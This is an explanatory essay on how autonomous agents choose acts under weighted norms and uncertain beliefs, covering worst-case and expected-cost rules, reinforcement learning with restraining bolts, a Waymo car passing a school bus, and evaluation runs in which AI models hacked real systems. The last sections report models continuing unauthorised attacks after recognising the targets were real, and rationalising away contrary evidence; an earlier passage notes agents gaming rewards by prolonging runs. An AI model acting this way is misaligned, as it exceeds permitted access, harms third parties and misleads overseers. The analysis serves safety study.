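Asking a person first works only when someone can answer in time. If a self-driving car has an ambulance behind it and can't see the lane to its right, it has a few seconds to decide whether to move over or stay.

Engesser and Ciabattoni treat choosing an act under uncertainty as an optimisation problem. The designer gives each norm a weight, and the agent chooses the act for which the violated norms have the lowest total weight. The software can calculate this total from the facts or from the agent's beliefs, and the two methods may lead to different choices.

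### The decision problem

The problem starts from a finite list of atoms, or statements that are either true or false. Some concern the world, some the agent's beliefs, and some whether a norm exists. The designer sorts the atoms and then adds norms and weights.

| Part of the problem | For the car |
|---|---|
| Atoms fixed as true, whatever the agent decides | e, both norms, and the car's beliefs in e and in both norms; also c, if there is a cyclist |
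| Atoms fixed as false | B c and B ¬c, because the car is undecided; also c, if there is no cyclist |
| Decision atoms, which the agent sets | r |
| Constraint on decisions | None, so the car can move right or stay |
| Norms that count | O(r\|e) and F(r\|c) |
| Weights (positive whole numbers) | 1 for O(r\|e), 2 for F(r\|c) |

If both norms exist, the car violates O(r|e) by staying when e is true, and it violates F(r|c) by moving right when c is true. An act's violation cost is the sum of the weights of the norms it violates.

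Counting against the facts is simple, because the lists show whether each atom is true. To count against beliefs, the software does the count for the act in every state of the world that the agent's beliefs allow, and takes the highest result. It considers only states in which the agent's beliefs are true, since Engesser and Ciabattoni assume that the agent trusts itself. For the undecided car, the states differ in whether there is a cyclist.

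| Act | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car therefore stays. If a cyclist is there, staying is also the best act in fact. If the lane is empty, staying breaks the ambulance rule without protecting anyone.

The chosen act is only the least bad one, so it may still violate a norm. Here the lowest worst-case cost is 1, because staying breaks O(r|e) in every state. An optimiser always returns some act, so a designer must also check the cost to know whether the chosen act is expected to comply.

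Weights can replace the priority ranking that defeasible rules needed. They also handle duties that arise from a violation. Suppose the car must not hit the cyclist (weight 10) and must stop if it does (weight 3). Hitting the cyclist and stopping violates only the first duty, for a total of 10, while hitting the cyclist and driving on violates both, for a total of 13. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that the second total is higher whatever positive weights the designer picks, so the car still has a reason to stop after the collision.

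But adding weights can produce results that nobody intended. Suppose two more rules of weight 1 also require the car to move right, one to clear a junction and one to leave a bus lane. Staying now carries a penalty of 3, so the car moves right, for a penalty of 2, even if it can see the cyclist. To prevent this, the designer has to give the cyclist rule more weight than all the rules that could oppose it combined. The N-2APL agents avoid this problem because they never add priorities.

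A designer can accidentally count one violation twice. The list of norms may include both O(r|e) and the plain obligation O r, which follows from it when e is true. If each has weight 1, a single failure to move counts as two violations, and staying is penalized as heavily as the worst case of moving.

### When the car is mistaken

Engesser and Ciabattoni calculate the costs only for the undecided car. The table adds the cars that have decided, using the same definitions and weights. Staying costs 1 in every row by both measures, because the ambulance is there and the car knows it.

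| The car believes | On the right | Moving, by belief | Moving, in fact | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Nobody | 2 | 0 | Stays |
| Undecided | A cyclist | 2 | 2 | Stays |
| Nobody is there | Nobody | 0 | 0 | Moves |
| Nobody is there | A cyclist | 0 | 2 | Moves |
| A cyclist is there | Nobody | 2 | 0 | Stays |
| A cyclist is there | A cyclist | 2 | 2 | Stays |

Assuming the worst case makes an agent careful about what it doesn't know, but doesn't protect it from false beliefs, because the worst case covers only the states that the agent's beliefs allow. In the fourth row, the car has already excluded the true state. It expects a loss of 0 but incurs a loss of 2, when staying would have meant a loss of 1.

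Averaging over the possibilities doesn't help either, as an example that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take from the 1982 film *The Verdict* shows. An anaesthetic is safe only if the patient has eaten nothing for at least eight hours. The patient had a full meal an hour before reaching the hospital, but the chart has the wrong figure, and the anaesthetist believes it. In their logic, believing something means giving it probability 1, and an agent ought, relative to its beliefs, to do what has the highest expected utility. The anaesthetist gives probability 0 to a recent meal, so the harm the anaesthetic would do after one doesn't affect her average. She therefore ought, in that sense, to give the anaesthetic, which kills the patient.

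An agent that is so sure also needs a way to change its mind. The usual formula for updating a probability on new evidence divides by the probability the agent gave that evidence beforehand, so the result is undefined if the car gave a cyclist probability 0 and then sees one. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid this by taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them, so the agent can have a defined belief even after it sees something it had ruled out.

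### Worst case or expected cost

To extend Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, suppose the car's detector gives a probability p that a cyclist is there. Moving right incurs a loss of 2 if the cyclist is there and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is 2p. Staying incurs a loss of 1. A car that minimises expected loss therefore moves when p is below 0.5, while a car that minimises the worst-case loss moves only when p is 0.

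Averaging requires a weight for each open possibility. Cignarale makes the weights equal, the assumption Engesser and Ciabattoni object to. With equal weights, the answer depends on how finely the modeller describes the possibilities.

| Possibilities the modeller lists | Average cost of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist; empty lane | 1 | Either |
| Cyclist; empty lane; lane with a litter bin | 0.67 | Move |
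| Cyclist close by; cyclist further back; empty lane | 1.33 | Stay |

The road is the same in every row. The worst case of moving is 2 in all of them, so the worst-case rule doesn't have this defect. But the objection is to equal weights, not averaging itself. A detector that reports p = 0.1 provides a weight, which doesn't change when a litter bin is mentioned.

The detector may be wrong about p. If cyclists are actually there in 60 percent of the cases where it reports 0.1, the car will move right at a true average loss of 1.2, when it could have stayed at a loss of 1. The worst-case rule does not use probabilities, so this error does not affect it unless the detector has ruled the cyclist out altogether.

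The two rules also use the weights differently. In this example, the worst-case rule uses only their order, so the car behaves the same whether the cyclist rule weighs 2 or 2,000. The expected-cost rule uses their ratio, which someone then has to justify. With weights 1 and 2, it sends the car to the right even when there is a 40 percent chance of a cyclist, which no road authority would accept. If the car should stay unless the chance is below 1 in 1,000, the cyclist rule has to weigh 1,000 times as much as the ambulance rule.

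The worst-case rule is simple because it ignores how unlikely a possibility is. In the miners case, it requires the rescuers to leave both shafts open even if they have a map that is right 999 times in 1,000, so one miner is certain to drown.

Ruling out a cyclist when the probability of one is below a threshold, such as 0.01, brings the two rules closer together, but the same threshold then applies to every norm. A threshold of 0.01 is too strict for a rule against splashing pedestrians and too lax for a rule against running them over. It also leaves out small risks that accumulate, whereas expected cost adds them together. If the car passes ten independent hazards, each with a probability of 0.009, it ignores all ten, although the chance that at least one of them is real is 8.6 percent.

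Expected cost seems the better rule when someone has checked the detector's probabilities against outcomes and can justify the weights. When the probabilities are little better than guesses, choosing by the worst case is safer, though it will delay many ambulances. Neither calculation, as set out here, includes the option of looking again before acting.

The expected-cost rule also extends more easily to a whole course of action. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) applies weighted norms to a simulated cleaning robot. Unlike the car, which is uncertain about what is there now, the robot knows the current state of the rooms but not where the person it works for will go or make a mess next. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people who are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not injuring people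 or letting them be injured.

An existing planning method looks for the policy most likely to satisfy all the norms at once. When norms conflict, that probability is 0 for every policy, so the method can't rank the policies. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend any norm at any time step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The robot then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, so it suspends norms as little and as briefly as possible.

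Under these weights, one step of damage counts as much as a 1 in 200 chance of one step of injury to a person. The penalty for a dirty room recurs at each step, so a room that stays dirty for 200 steps also counts as much as one step of damage, before any discount for the future. Whoever picks the weights should work through a few such trade-offs and ask whether they are acceptable.

### When the two counts must agree

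The car's cost by belief differs from its cost in fact because its rules depend on e and c, facts that the car can be unsure or wrong about. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two costs are equal if the problem meets two conditions, which they call locality and truthfulness.

A problem is local if the following hold for every norm:

- The agent has a definite belief about whether the norm exists, unless the agent itself decides that.
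- The agent has a definite belief about whether what the norm requires or forbids is the case, unless that is the agent's own decision, as r is.
- The norm's condition, if it has one, refers only to the agent's own beliefs.

A problem is truthful if every belief the agent has about a fixed atom is correct, though the agent may still be undecided about some atoms. A background requirement, decision-soundness, is that at least one decision is available and every available decision is consistent with the fixed atoms.

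Given all this, the cost by belief equals the cost in fact for every available decision, so the same acts are best on both counts. The proof works by looking at what a violation depends on, namely the act, the condition and the existence of the norm. The agent is right about its own act by assumption. The condition refers only to the agent's beliefs, and these are the same in both counts. If the car is undecided about the cyclist, then "the car cannot rule out a cyclist" is true whether or not one is there. Finally, locality gives the agent a definite belief about whether the norm exists, and truthfulness makes that belief correct. So both counts find the same violations. (The same reasoning covers norms about something other than the agent's own decision.)

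Locality alone removes the need to consider a worst case, because an act then violates the same norms in every state the agent's beliefs allow.

The rewritten rules O(r|B e ∧ ¬M c) and F(r|M c) make the car's problem local. Engesser and Ciabattoni give each rule a weight of 1 and assume that the lane is empty and the car is undecided. The penalty on both counts is then 1 for moving right and 0 for staying.

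### Handing the problem to a solver

With one decision atom, the car can simply compare two acts. With 30 separate yes-or-no decisions, there are more than a billion combinations. Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to translate any local, decision-sound problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem for which efficient solvers exist. Its input is a set of logical clauses. The solver must satisfy the hard clauses, but it may leave soft clauses unsatisfied at the price of their weights, and it looks for the cheapest way to do so. The translation goes as follows:

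1. Keep the decision atoms as variables, and write the constraint on decisions as hard clauses.
2. In each norm's violation condition, replace everything except the decisions with "true" or "false", according to what the agent believes.
3. Give each norm a variable z, and add hard clauses that make z true exactly when the agent's decision violates the norm.
4. For each norm, add the soft clause "not z" with the norm's weight.

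For the undecided car, the condition of the rewritten ambulance rule is false, so its z is false whatever the car does. The condition of the rewritten cyclist rule is true, so its z has the same value as r. The solver returns "stay" because both soft clauses hold if r is false, whereas one fails, with a penalty of 1, if r is true.

The translation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Solving the translated problem can still take exponential time in the worst case, though MaxSAT solvers can solve many large problems in practice. The translation uses only the decisions, the norms' weights and the agent's beliefs, so a car could run it on board. The method finds the best acts according to the car's beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Truthfulness is needed only to guarantee that these acts are also the best in fact.

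The original pair of rules is not local, so the translation doesn't apply to it. The car can try both answers to one open question, but each further open question may double the number of states to consider. Engesser and Ciabattoni say an immediate goal is to extend their work to such problems. Their October 2026 paper is theoretical, with proofs and small worked examples. They leave implementing the translation and measuring how well it scales to future work.

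### What equal costs leave out

The equality does not guarantee that the car obeys the traffic code. The next table shows the results when the car follows the rewritten rules but is judged by the original ones, with their weights of 1 and 2. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the costs under the rewritten rules for the third row, and the rest follows from their definitions. In every row, the ambulance is there, and the car's beliefs about the ambulance and the rewritten rules are correct.

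| The car believes | On the right | What the car does | Rewritten rules, by belief | Rewritten rules, in fact | Original rules, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | Nobody | Moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody is there | A cyclist | Moves | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Undecided | Nobody | Stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Undecided | A cyclist | Stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A cyclist is there | Nobody | Stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |
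| A cyclist is there | A cyclist | Stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two columns for the rewritten rules contain only zeros. In the second row, the car moves into a cyclist's path, yet no violation is recorded. The rewritten ambulance rule even requires the move, and staying would incur a penalty of 1 on both counts.

The proposition doesn't strictly cover that row, because the car has a false belief and the problem is therefore not truthful. The costs are still equal, because the rewritten rules depend on whether the car has ruled out a cyclist, which it has, even though it was wrong to do so. For the costs to be equal here, the car must be right about the rules but need not be right about the cyclist.

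A car can meet both conditions and still break the original rules, as the third row shows. The problem there is local and truthful, since the car is undecided and has no false beliefs, but the car breaks O(r|e) by staying in its lane when the lane to the right is empty.

In the last row, all of the car's beliefs are correct, but it still has a cost of 1 under the original rules, because with an ambulance behind it and a cyclist beside it, every act breaks one of them. The rewritten ambulance rule has an exception for this case, so the rewriting changed what the rules require as well as what triggers them. An engineer who rewrites the rules to make the problem solvable may not notice that their requirements have changed.

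So the equal costs show only that the car complied with the rewritten rules. An auditor who wants to know whether it broke F(r|c) has to find out whether a cyclist was there.

### A false belief about the rules

The two counts differ again when the car is wrong about a norm. Suppose F(r|M c) is in force, but the undecided car's rule base is out of date and it believes there is no such rule. The problem is still local, because the belief is definite. By the car's beliefs, moving and staying both have a count of 0, but in fact moving has a count of 1. The car's rules give it no reason to prefer staying, so its goal of saving time may decide what it does.

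The result is worse if the old rule base also contains a repealed rule, O(r|B e), which requires the car to move right for any ambulance. By the car's beliefs, staying now violates one rule and moving violates none, so the car moves. In fact, moving violates one rule and staying violates none. This reversal occurs even though every rule's condition refers to the car's beliefs and the car has no false belief about the road.

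If the car is undecided about whether a norm exists, locality fails. The worst-case rule then treats the norm as in force, while the expected-cost rule multiplies the norm's weight by the probability that it exists. The car at the red light put the probability of a ban on turning at 1/3. If breaking the ban would cost 2 and waiting costs 1, turning has an expected cost of 0.67, so the car turns under the expected-cost rule but waits under the worst-case rule.

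*NormGym* (2026) isolates ignorance of the norm. A newcomer joins a simulated community where it can observe the whole state of the environment and everybody's actions, but not the norm, which stays fixed throughout an episode. Every breach by any agent draws a public sanction, so the newcomer learns of it immediately. The newcomer also loses a fixed amount of reward for each of its own breaches. Sanctions depend on the true norm, regardless of what the newcomer believes.

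The designer supplies one set of weights for both ways of counting, so neither will reveal a bad weight. If the cyclist rule weighs too little, both will give the same wrong act.

### Learning to comply

So far the agent has used explicit rules to work out how bad each act would be. A reinforcement learning agent instead tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns a policy, which specifies what to do in each state. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) combines this kind of learning with explicit rules. Its title refers to the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority writes its requirements in a temporal logic, and the agent receives extra reward for satisfying them.

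In De Giacomo and colleagues' work on restraining bolts, the agent and the authority observe the world through different features. For example, a car could steer by its own camera while the authority's restraining bolt assesses it with data from a roadside unit. This is close to the distinction between belief and fact. They show that, under general circumstances, the agent can still learn to conform as far as possible.

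An agent rewarded for complying with a conditional norm can collect rewards by prolonging its run, because it counts as complying whenever the norm doesn't apply. For example, a car that earned a point for every minute without hitting a cyclist could keep earning points by driving round the block. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalise violations without rewarding compliance. They still had to find the penalties by trial and error.

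In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) compute the penalties for violating norms. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for each goal.) The designer ranks the norms, and a program finds the policies that would be best under some choice of penalties. From these it picks the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, breaking ties by the second norm, and so on. Later violations count less than earlier ones. Linear programming then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under those penalties respects the ranking.

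In the simulated landscape used to test the method, a merchant gathers wood and ore, sells them at a market and may meet bandits on the way.

| Experiment | Norms | Computed penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Reach the market before sundown (first priority); avoid dangerous areas (second) | 15.5; 57.5 | To cross the one dangerous area on the only way to the market, and to avoid another that led to more resources |
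| Duty after a violation | Avoid dangerous areas; if bandits attack there, give up the goods | 2.9; 67.7 | To give up the goods in the area it was forced to cross, and to avoid the next |
| Change of norm | Do not cut wood; after 15 steps, a merchant without wood may cut some | 88.1; −88.1 for the permission | To leave the first tree alone, cut the second, and then stop |

In the first experiment, the less important norm has the larger penalty, probably because the penalties have to offset the merchant's other rewards. Reaching the market is profitable anyway, whereas the dangerous area the merchant should avoid lies on the way to more resources. The penalties are the smallest numbers that produce the right behaviour on this map, so unlike Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights, they don't measure importance. The program would have to compute them again for a different map. Computing them for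 the two norms in this experiment took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 GB of memory.

The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. A labelling function marks which statements are true in each state, for example that the merchant is in a dangerous area, and the learning program counts violations from those labels. In a simulator the labels are correct. If a car's own camera supplied them during training and missed cyclists in the rain, the car would never receive a penalty for moving right in the rain. It would learn to treat that move as permitted, and so to comply with the norm according to its beliefs rather than the facts.

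Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, acknowledge this problem, warning that wrong labels lead to missed or unwarranted penalties. They leave recognizing labels to future work. Their experiments use correct labels in the game Pac-Man, with neural networks in place of tables. Computing exact penalties was no longer feasible, so they tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and kept the best.

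A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat ghosts. This norm cut the number eaten per game from about 3.7 to fewer than 0.01, but it also lowered a typical score from about 1,490 to 870. A "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, so it has to tell them apart. When a DQN, a type of neural network, learned from screen images instead of ready-made features, its violations of the vegetarian norm rose from 0.05 to 0.10 per game. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the ghosts' colours, which turn very pale when the ghosts are edible. The image-based agent broke the vegan norm, for which colour is irrelevant, only 0.0009 times per game. Weak perception thus led to more violations of the norm that depended on telling colours apart, even though the penalties had been correct throughout training.

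Another learning method, PPO, also seemed to have trouble telling the ghosts apart, this time with the ready-made features. It broke the vegetarian norm 0.02 times per game, against 0.05 for DQN with the same features, but it ate only 0.7 of the permitted blue ghosts per game, against DQN's 1.9. It had in effect learned not to eat a ghost that might be orange, much as the undecided car stays in its lane.

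Unlike the results for the merchant, these are measurements and carry no guarantee. When a second norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points and the vegan norm still applied, PPO missed the deadline in about 4 percent of games and DQN in about 41 percent. DQN won only 18 percent of its games under those norms.

The Pac-Man study also drops strict priority between norms. Suppose a self-driving car's first priority is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under a strict ranking the car learns to stay there. The worst-case rule also keeps it there if a collision counts as worse than refusing to drive, because a collision is possible on any journey. Neufeld and colleagues instead give each rank ten times the weight of the one below it, rather than infinitely more. When they raised that factor for one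 set of norms, compliance with the top norm improved only marginally and compliance with the lower one became much worse.

A learned policy still depends on a probability, even though nobody wrote it down. Suppose a car trains with penalties of 1 for breaking the ambulance rule and 2 for breaking the cyclist rule, and that when a parked van blocks its view, there is a cyclist behind the van 10 percent of the time. The average penalty is then 0.2 for moving right and 1 for staying, so the car learns to move right. If its owner takes it to a city where there is a cyclist 60 percent of the time, the average penalty for moving right rises to 1.2, but the car will keep doing it until somebody retrains it. If the car calculated expected penalties explicitly, the engineer could change the probability p instead of retraining it.

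## Checking a belief before and during the act

The calculations so far have taken the agent's belief or probability as given. In two incidents from 2026, agents had time to check a belief and had evidence against it, but acted on it anyway and broke a rule. In the first, a driverless car asked a person about a school bus and got a wrong answer. In the second, the people running a security test gave language models a false description of their surroundings, and some kept going after they saw signs that it was false.

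### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the driver's side, were out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account of what followed, based on video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

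An empty driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the people who advise its cars from a distance. A fourth car drove past the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

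It was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or say whether the passing cars influenced the agent or the software. It had not determined a probable cause when it published the account on 3 March.

Under section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code*, a driver who approaches a school bus from either direction must stop if the bus has stopped for a student and has its visual signal on. The driver may not go on until the bus moves, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the visual signal is turned off. Drivers on the other side of a physically divided road are exempt, but only a left-turn lane separated the two directions of traffic on East Oltorf Street, and a left-turn lane doesn't count as a divider.

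The statute can be written as a record with a deadline, (a, F(g), m ∨ d ∨ ¬a, fine₄), where ∨ means "or". Here a means that a school bus has stopped for a student with its signal on, g that the car goes past it, m that the bus has moved off, and d that its driver has waved the car on. The condition and all three endings are facts about the bus and its driver. An answer from Michigan is not one of these facts, so it could only be evidence about a.

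If the car's software treats such an answer as final, the car goes from being undecided about whether a signal is active (a) to believing ¬a. A car instructed F(g|M a), "do not pass if you cannot rule out an active signal", would then comply with its own instruction while breaking the statute.

The prompt also combined two questions. "No" is correct both when the vehicle is not a school bus and when it is a school bus with its signals off, so the car could not distinguish the two cases from the agent's answer.

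### A fix for a different mistake

Waymo had already recalled its software because of school buses. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off.

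Waymo's engineers found a cause that month, which the company describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

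Those cars ranked two norms wrongly, and it seems they often had a false belief as well. Waymo corrected the ranking, so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying put for a bus with its signals on. With this fix, a car will stay where it is even if it still wrongly believes it is in the way. But the fix doesn't help if the car believes the signals are off, because it then detects no conflict between the two norms.

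Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, so the car in Austin presumably had the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have happened while Waymo was still updating the cars.

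On 3 December, less than six weeks before the Austin incident, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA asked what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed.

According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

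### How much a "no" is worth

As an invented example of how a car could weigh an adviser's answer, suppose its camera images indicate a 90 percent chance that the signals are active. The adviser wrongly says "no" in 2 percent of cases with active signals and correctly says "no" in 95 percent of cases without them.

In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and the adviser says "no" in 18 of these. The signals are inactive in the other 100, and the adviser says "no" in 95 of those. So 18 of the 113 "no" answers are wrong, and the chance that the signals are active after a "no" is about 0.16. If an illegal pass has a weight of 20 and a delay has a weight of 1, going has an expected loss of about 3.2, compared with 1 for waiting, so the car should wait. Waiting would still be better with any weight above about 6 for an illegal pass.

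Changing one assumption at a time gives different results.

| What changes | Chance of active signals after "no" | Expected cost of going | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 3.2 | Wait |
| The car starts at 60 percent | 0.03 | 0.6 | Go |
| The adviser misses active signals 10 percent of the time | 0.49 | 9.7 | Wait |
| A second adviser, whose errors are independent, also says "no" | 0.004 | 0.1 | Go |
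| A second adviser, who repeats half of the first one's misses, also says "no" | 0.09 | 1.8 | Wait |

The third row is probably closer to practice than the first. Cars send questions about the pictures that are difficult for them, and people may find those pictures difficult too. An adviser's average error rate over all pictures is therefore likely to be lower than the rate on these questions, so an engineer should measure the error rate on the questions that cars actually send.

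The last two rows differ because two advisers who look at the same blurred image don't provide independent evidence. Neither do drivers in a queue, so the cars that drove past the bus in Austin would have been poor evidence that its signals were off.

With the original figures, the car should not have asked for permission to go. It should wait whether it hears "yes", hears "no" or doesn't ask, so a single answer could not change what it ought to do. If it asks and always obeys the adviser, who is usually right, the 1,000 cases include 18 illegal passes, with a total loss of 360, and 887 delays, with a loss of 1 each. The average loss is about 1.25 per case, compared with 1 for a car that never asks and always waits.

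### From the answer to the act

The calculation suggests a procedure for an agent that can ask for advice:

1. Before asking, work out which answers would change the act. If none would, wait.
2. Ask about one fact at a time, and accept "I can't tell" as an answer.
3. Combine the answer with the agent's own evidence instead of replacing that evidence.
4. If the risk is still too high, ask again, preferably someone who has a different view of the scene.
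5. Otherwise stay put for as long as waiting is cheap and lawful.
6. Look again immediately before acting, and stop if what the agent sees conflicts with what it has concluded.

In the third step, the car must not count the same observation twice. If the starting figure of 90 percent already reflects flashing lights on the camera, the car must not lower its estimate because of the "no" and then raise it again because the same lights are still flashing. A change in the picture, such as a stop arm folding in, is new evidence.

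The software should also record when each answer was given and when it expires. An adviser can truthfully report that a school bus's signals are off, and the driver can switch them on three seconds later, so an answer about a school bus is of very little use after a few seconds.

Waiting is nearly ideal in front of a school bus. The law requires it if the signals are active, it does little harm if they are not, and the car will be able to detect when it no longer needs to wait. But a car with an ambulance behind it may break a rule by staying in its lane, and a car on a railway crossing can't wait at all. Designers should list the places where a car must not stop to check whether an action is permitted, so that it checks before it gets there.

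The car has to make its final check early enough to brake before it reaches the bus. If it detects its mistake when it is already beside the bus, it has no good option, because stopping would block the path the students may be about to take and driving on would continue the violation.

### When to take the cars off the road

Waymo also acted on a belief that needed checking. Axios reports that the company thought its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law.

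Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused. He asks what criteria a company should use for standing down when its cars are proven to be breaking road rules. He also asks why anyone should believe the next announcement of a fix, since by his count two fixes had already failed. He roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at handling stopped school buses, while Waymo claims they are better. Comparing the rates requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, a number NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025.

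Without that number, the reasoning that applies to one car also applies to the fleet. Keeping away from schools for a few hours a day loses some fares and makes some journeys longer, while continuing to drive near them puts children at risk if the fix has failed. Koopman also mentions putting safety drivers in the cars or routing the cars away from buses whose positions appear in online tracking apps. Rerouting protects students even when the car would misread the signals.

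One reader objects in a comment on Koopman's article that rare failures may be acceptable if self-driving cars save many lives overall. That is a fair argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a weak one against the district's request, which covered only certain places and times and would have kept most of the benefit.

A company can choose its stopping rule before it releases a fix. The rule could be that if one of its vehicles illegally passes even one bus after the update, the company suspends driving near schools at bus times until engineers have explained the incident. A rule chosen afterwards is more likely to suit whatever the company already wants to do.

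### Six runs that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation, and that three organisations were affected in total. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into another machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information.

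Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look.

The norm forbids attacking a system that belongs to a real outsider who has not agreed to the attack. A model can therefore be wrong about whether the target is real or whether its owner has agreed.

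| Model | What it first took the target to be | Evidence that the target was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The intended target, which had the same name | It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real | Continued in all four; in two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Part of a simulated internet | It considered early on that the internet might be real, in which case its plan would be an actual attack | Concluded again that it was in a simulation, and continued |
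| Internal research model (one run) | A simulated machine | The machine was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The research model made a mistake of fact and corrected it only after breaking in. Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have. Mythos 5 also made a mistake of fact, but it had noticed that it might be wrong and dismissed the possibility.

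Opus 4.7 differs because it had the facts about its target right and still continued the attack. In two of its runs, it apparently believed that the attack was permitted, which is a mistake about the second part of the condition. Anthropic mentions no such belief for the other two runs in its description of the incident. If there was none, the model continued knowingly, and more evidence that the target was real would not have stopped it. But elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic states that in the runs where the model continued, it did so because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge. The two passages don't quite agree, and Anthropic has not published transcripts of these runs.

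The Security Affairs article *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that an older Claude model stopped once researchers told it clearly that it had no authorisation. But in Anthropic's July report, none of the four Opus 4.7 runs stopped after recognising that the target was real, so the article may be describing a later test.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the models' own aims or conduct. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it added two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Its later assessment again lists biased reasoning as a recurring problem, which Security Affairs explains as reading the evidence selectively to favour whatever conclusion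 lets the model keep working. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

There is too little evidence to conclude that newer models stop more readily. The research model was the newest, but two of the models had one run each, in different scenarios, and Anthropic warns against drawing that conclusion without more tests.

### Which beliefs to recheck

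An agent can't recheck every belief before every step. A belief is most worth rechecking when the act is permitted only if the belief is true, an error would be hard to undo, and the agent got the belief from somebody else or formed it some time ago. Both incidents involved such beliefs.

| Belief | Source | When to recheck it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus's signals are off | A remote agent's answer | Immediately before moving | Compare the answer with the current camera image |
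| The update keeps cars from passing school buses | The company's engineers | After every report of a passed bus | Find the cause of that incident |
| The test has no internet access | A prompt written before the run | Before the run starts | Try to reach an outside address from inside the test |
| This machine belongs to the exercise | The model's own inference | Before the first act against the machine | Look it up in a list of machines that the testers control |

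People were responsible for the third check. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that validating all the internet access paths beforehand would have helped. Before relying on a barrier, a designer has the same duty to inquire as the agent, because a model that has just read that it has no internet access has little reason to test the claim.

Correcting the prompt might not have been enough. Anthropic mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after its testers deliberately gave it access. If the model knew it was online, a false belief about its connection can't explain those actions.

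### Evidence that should stop an act

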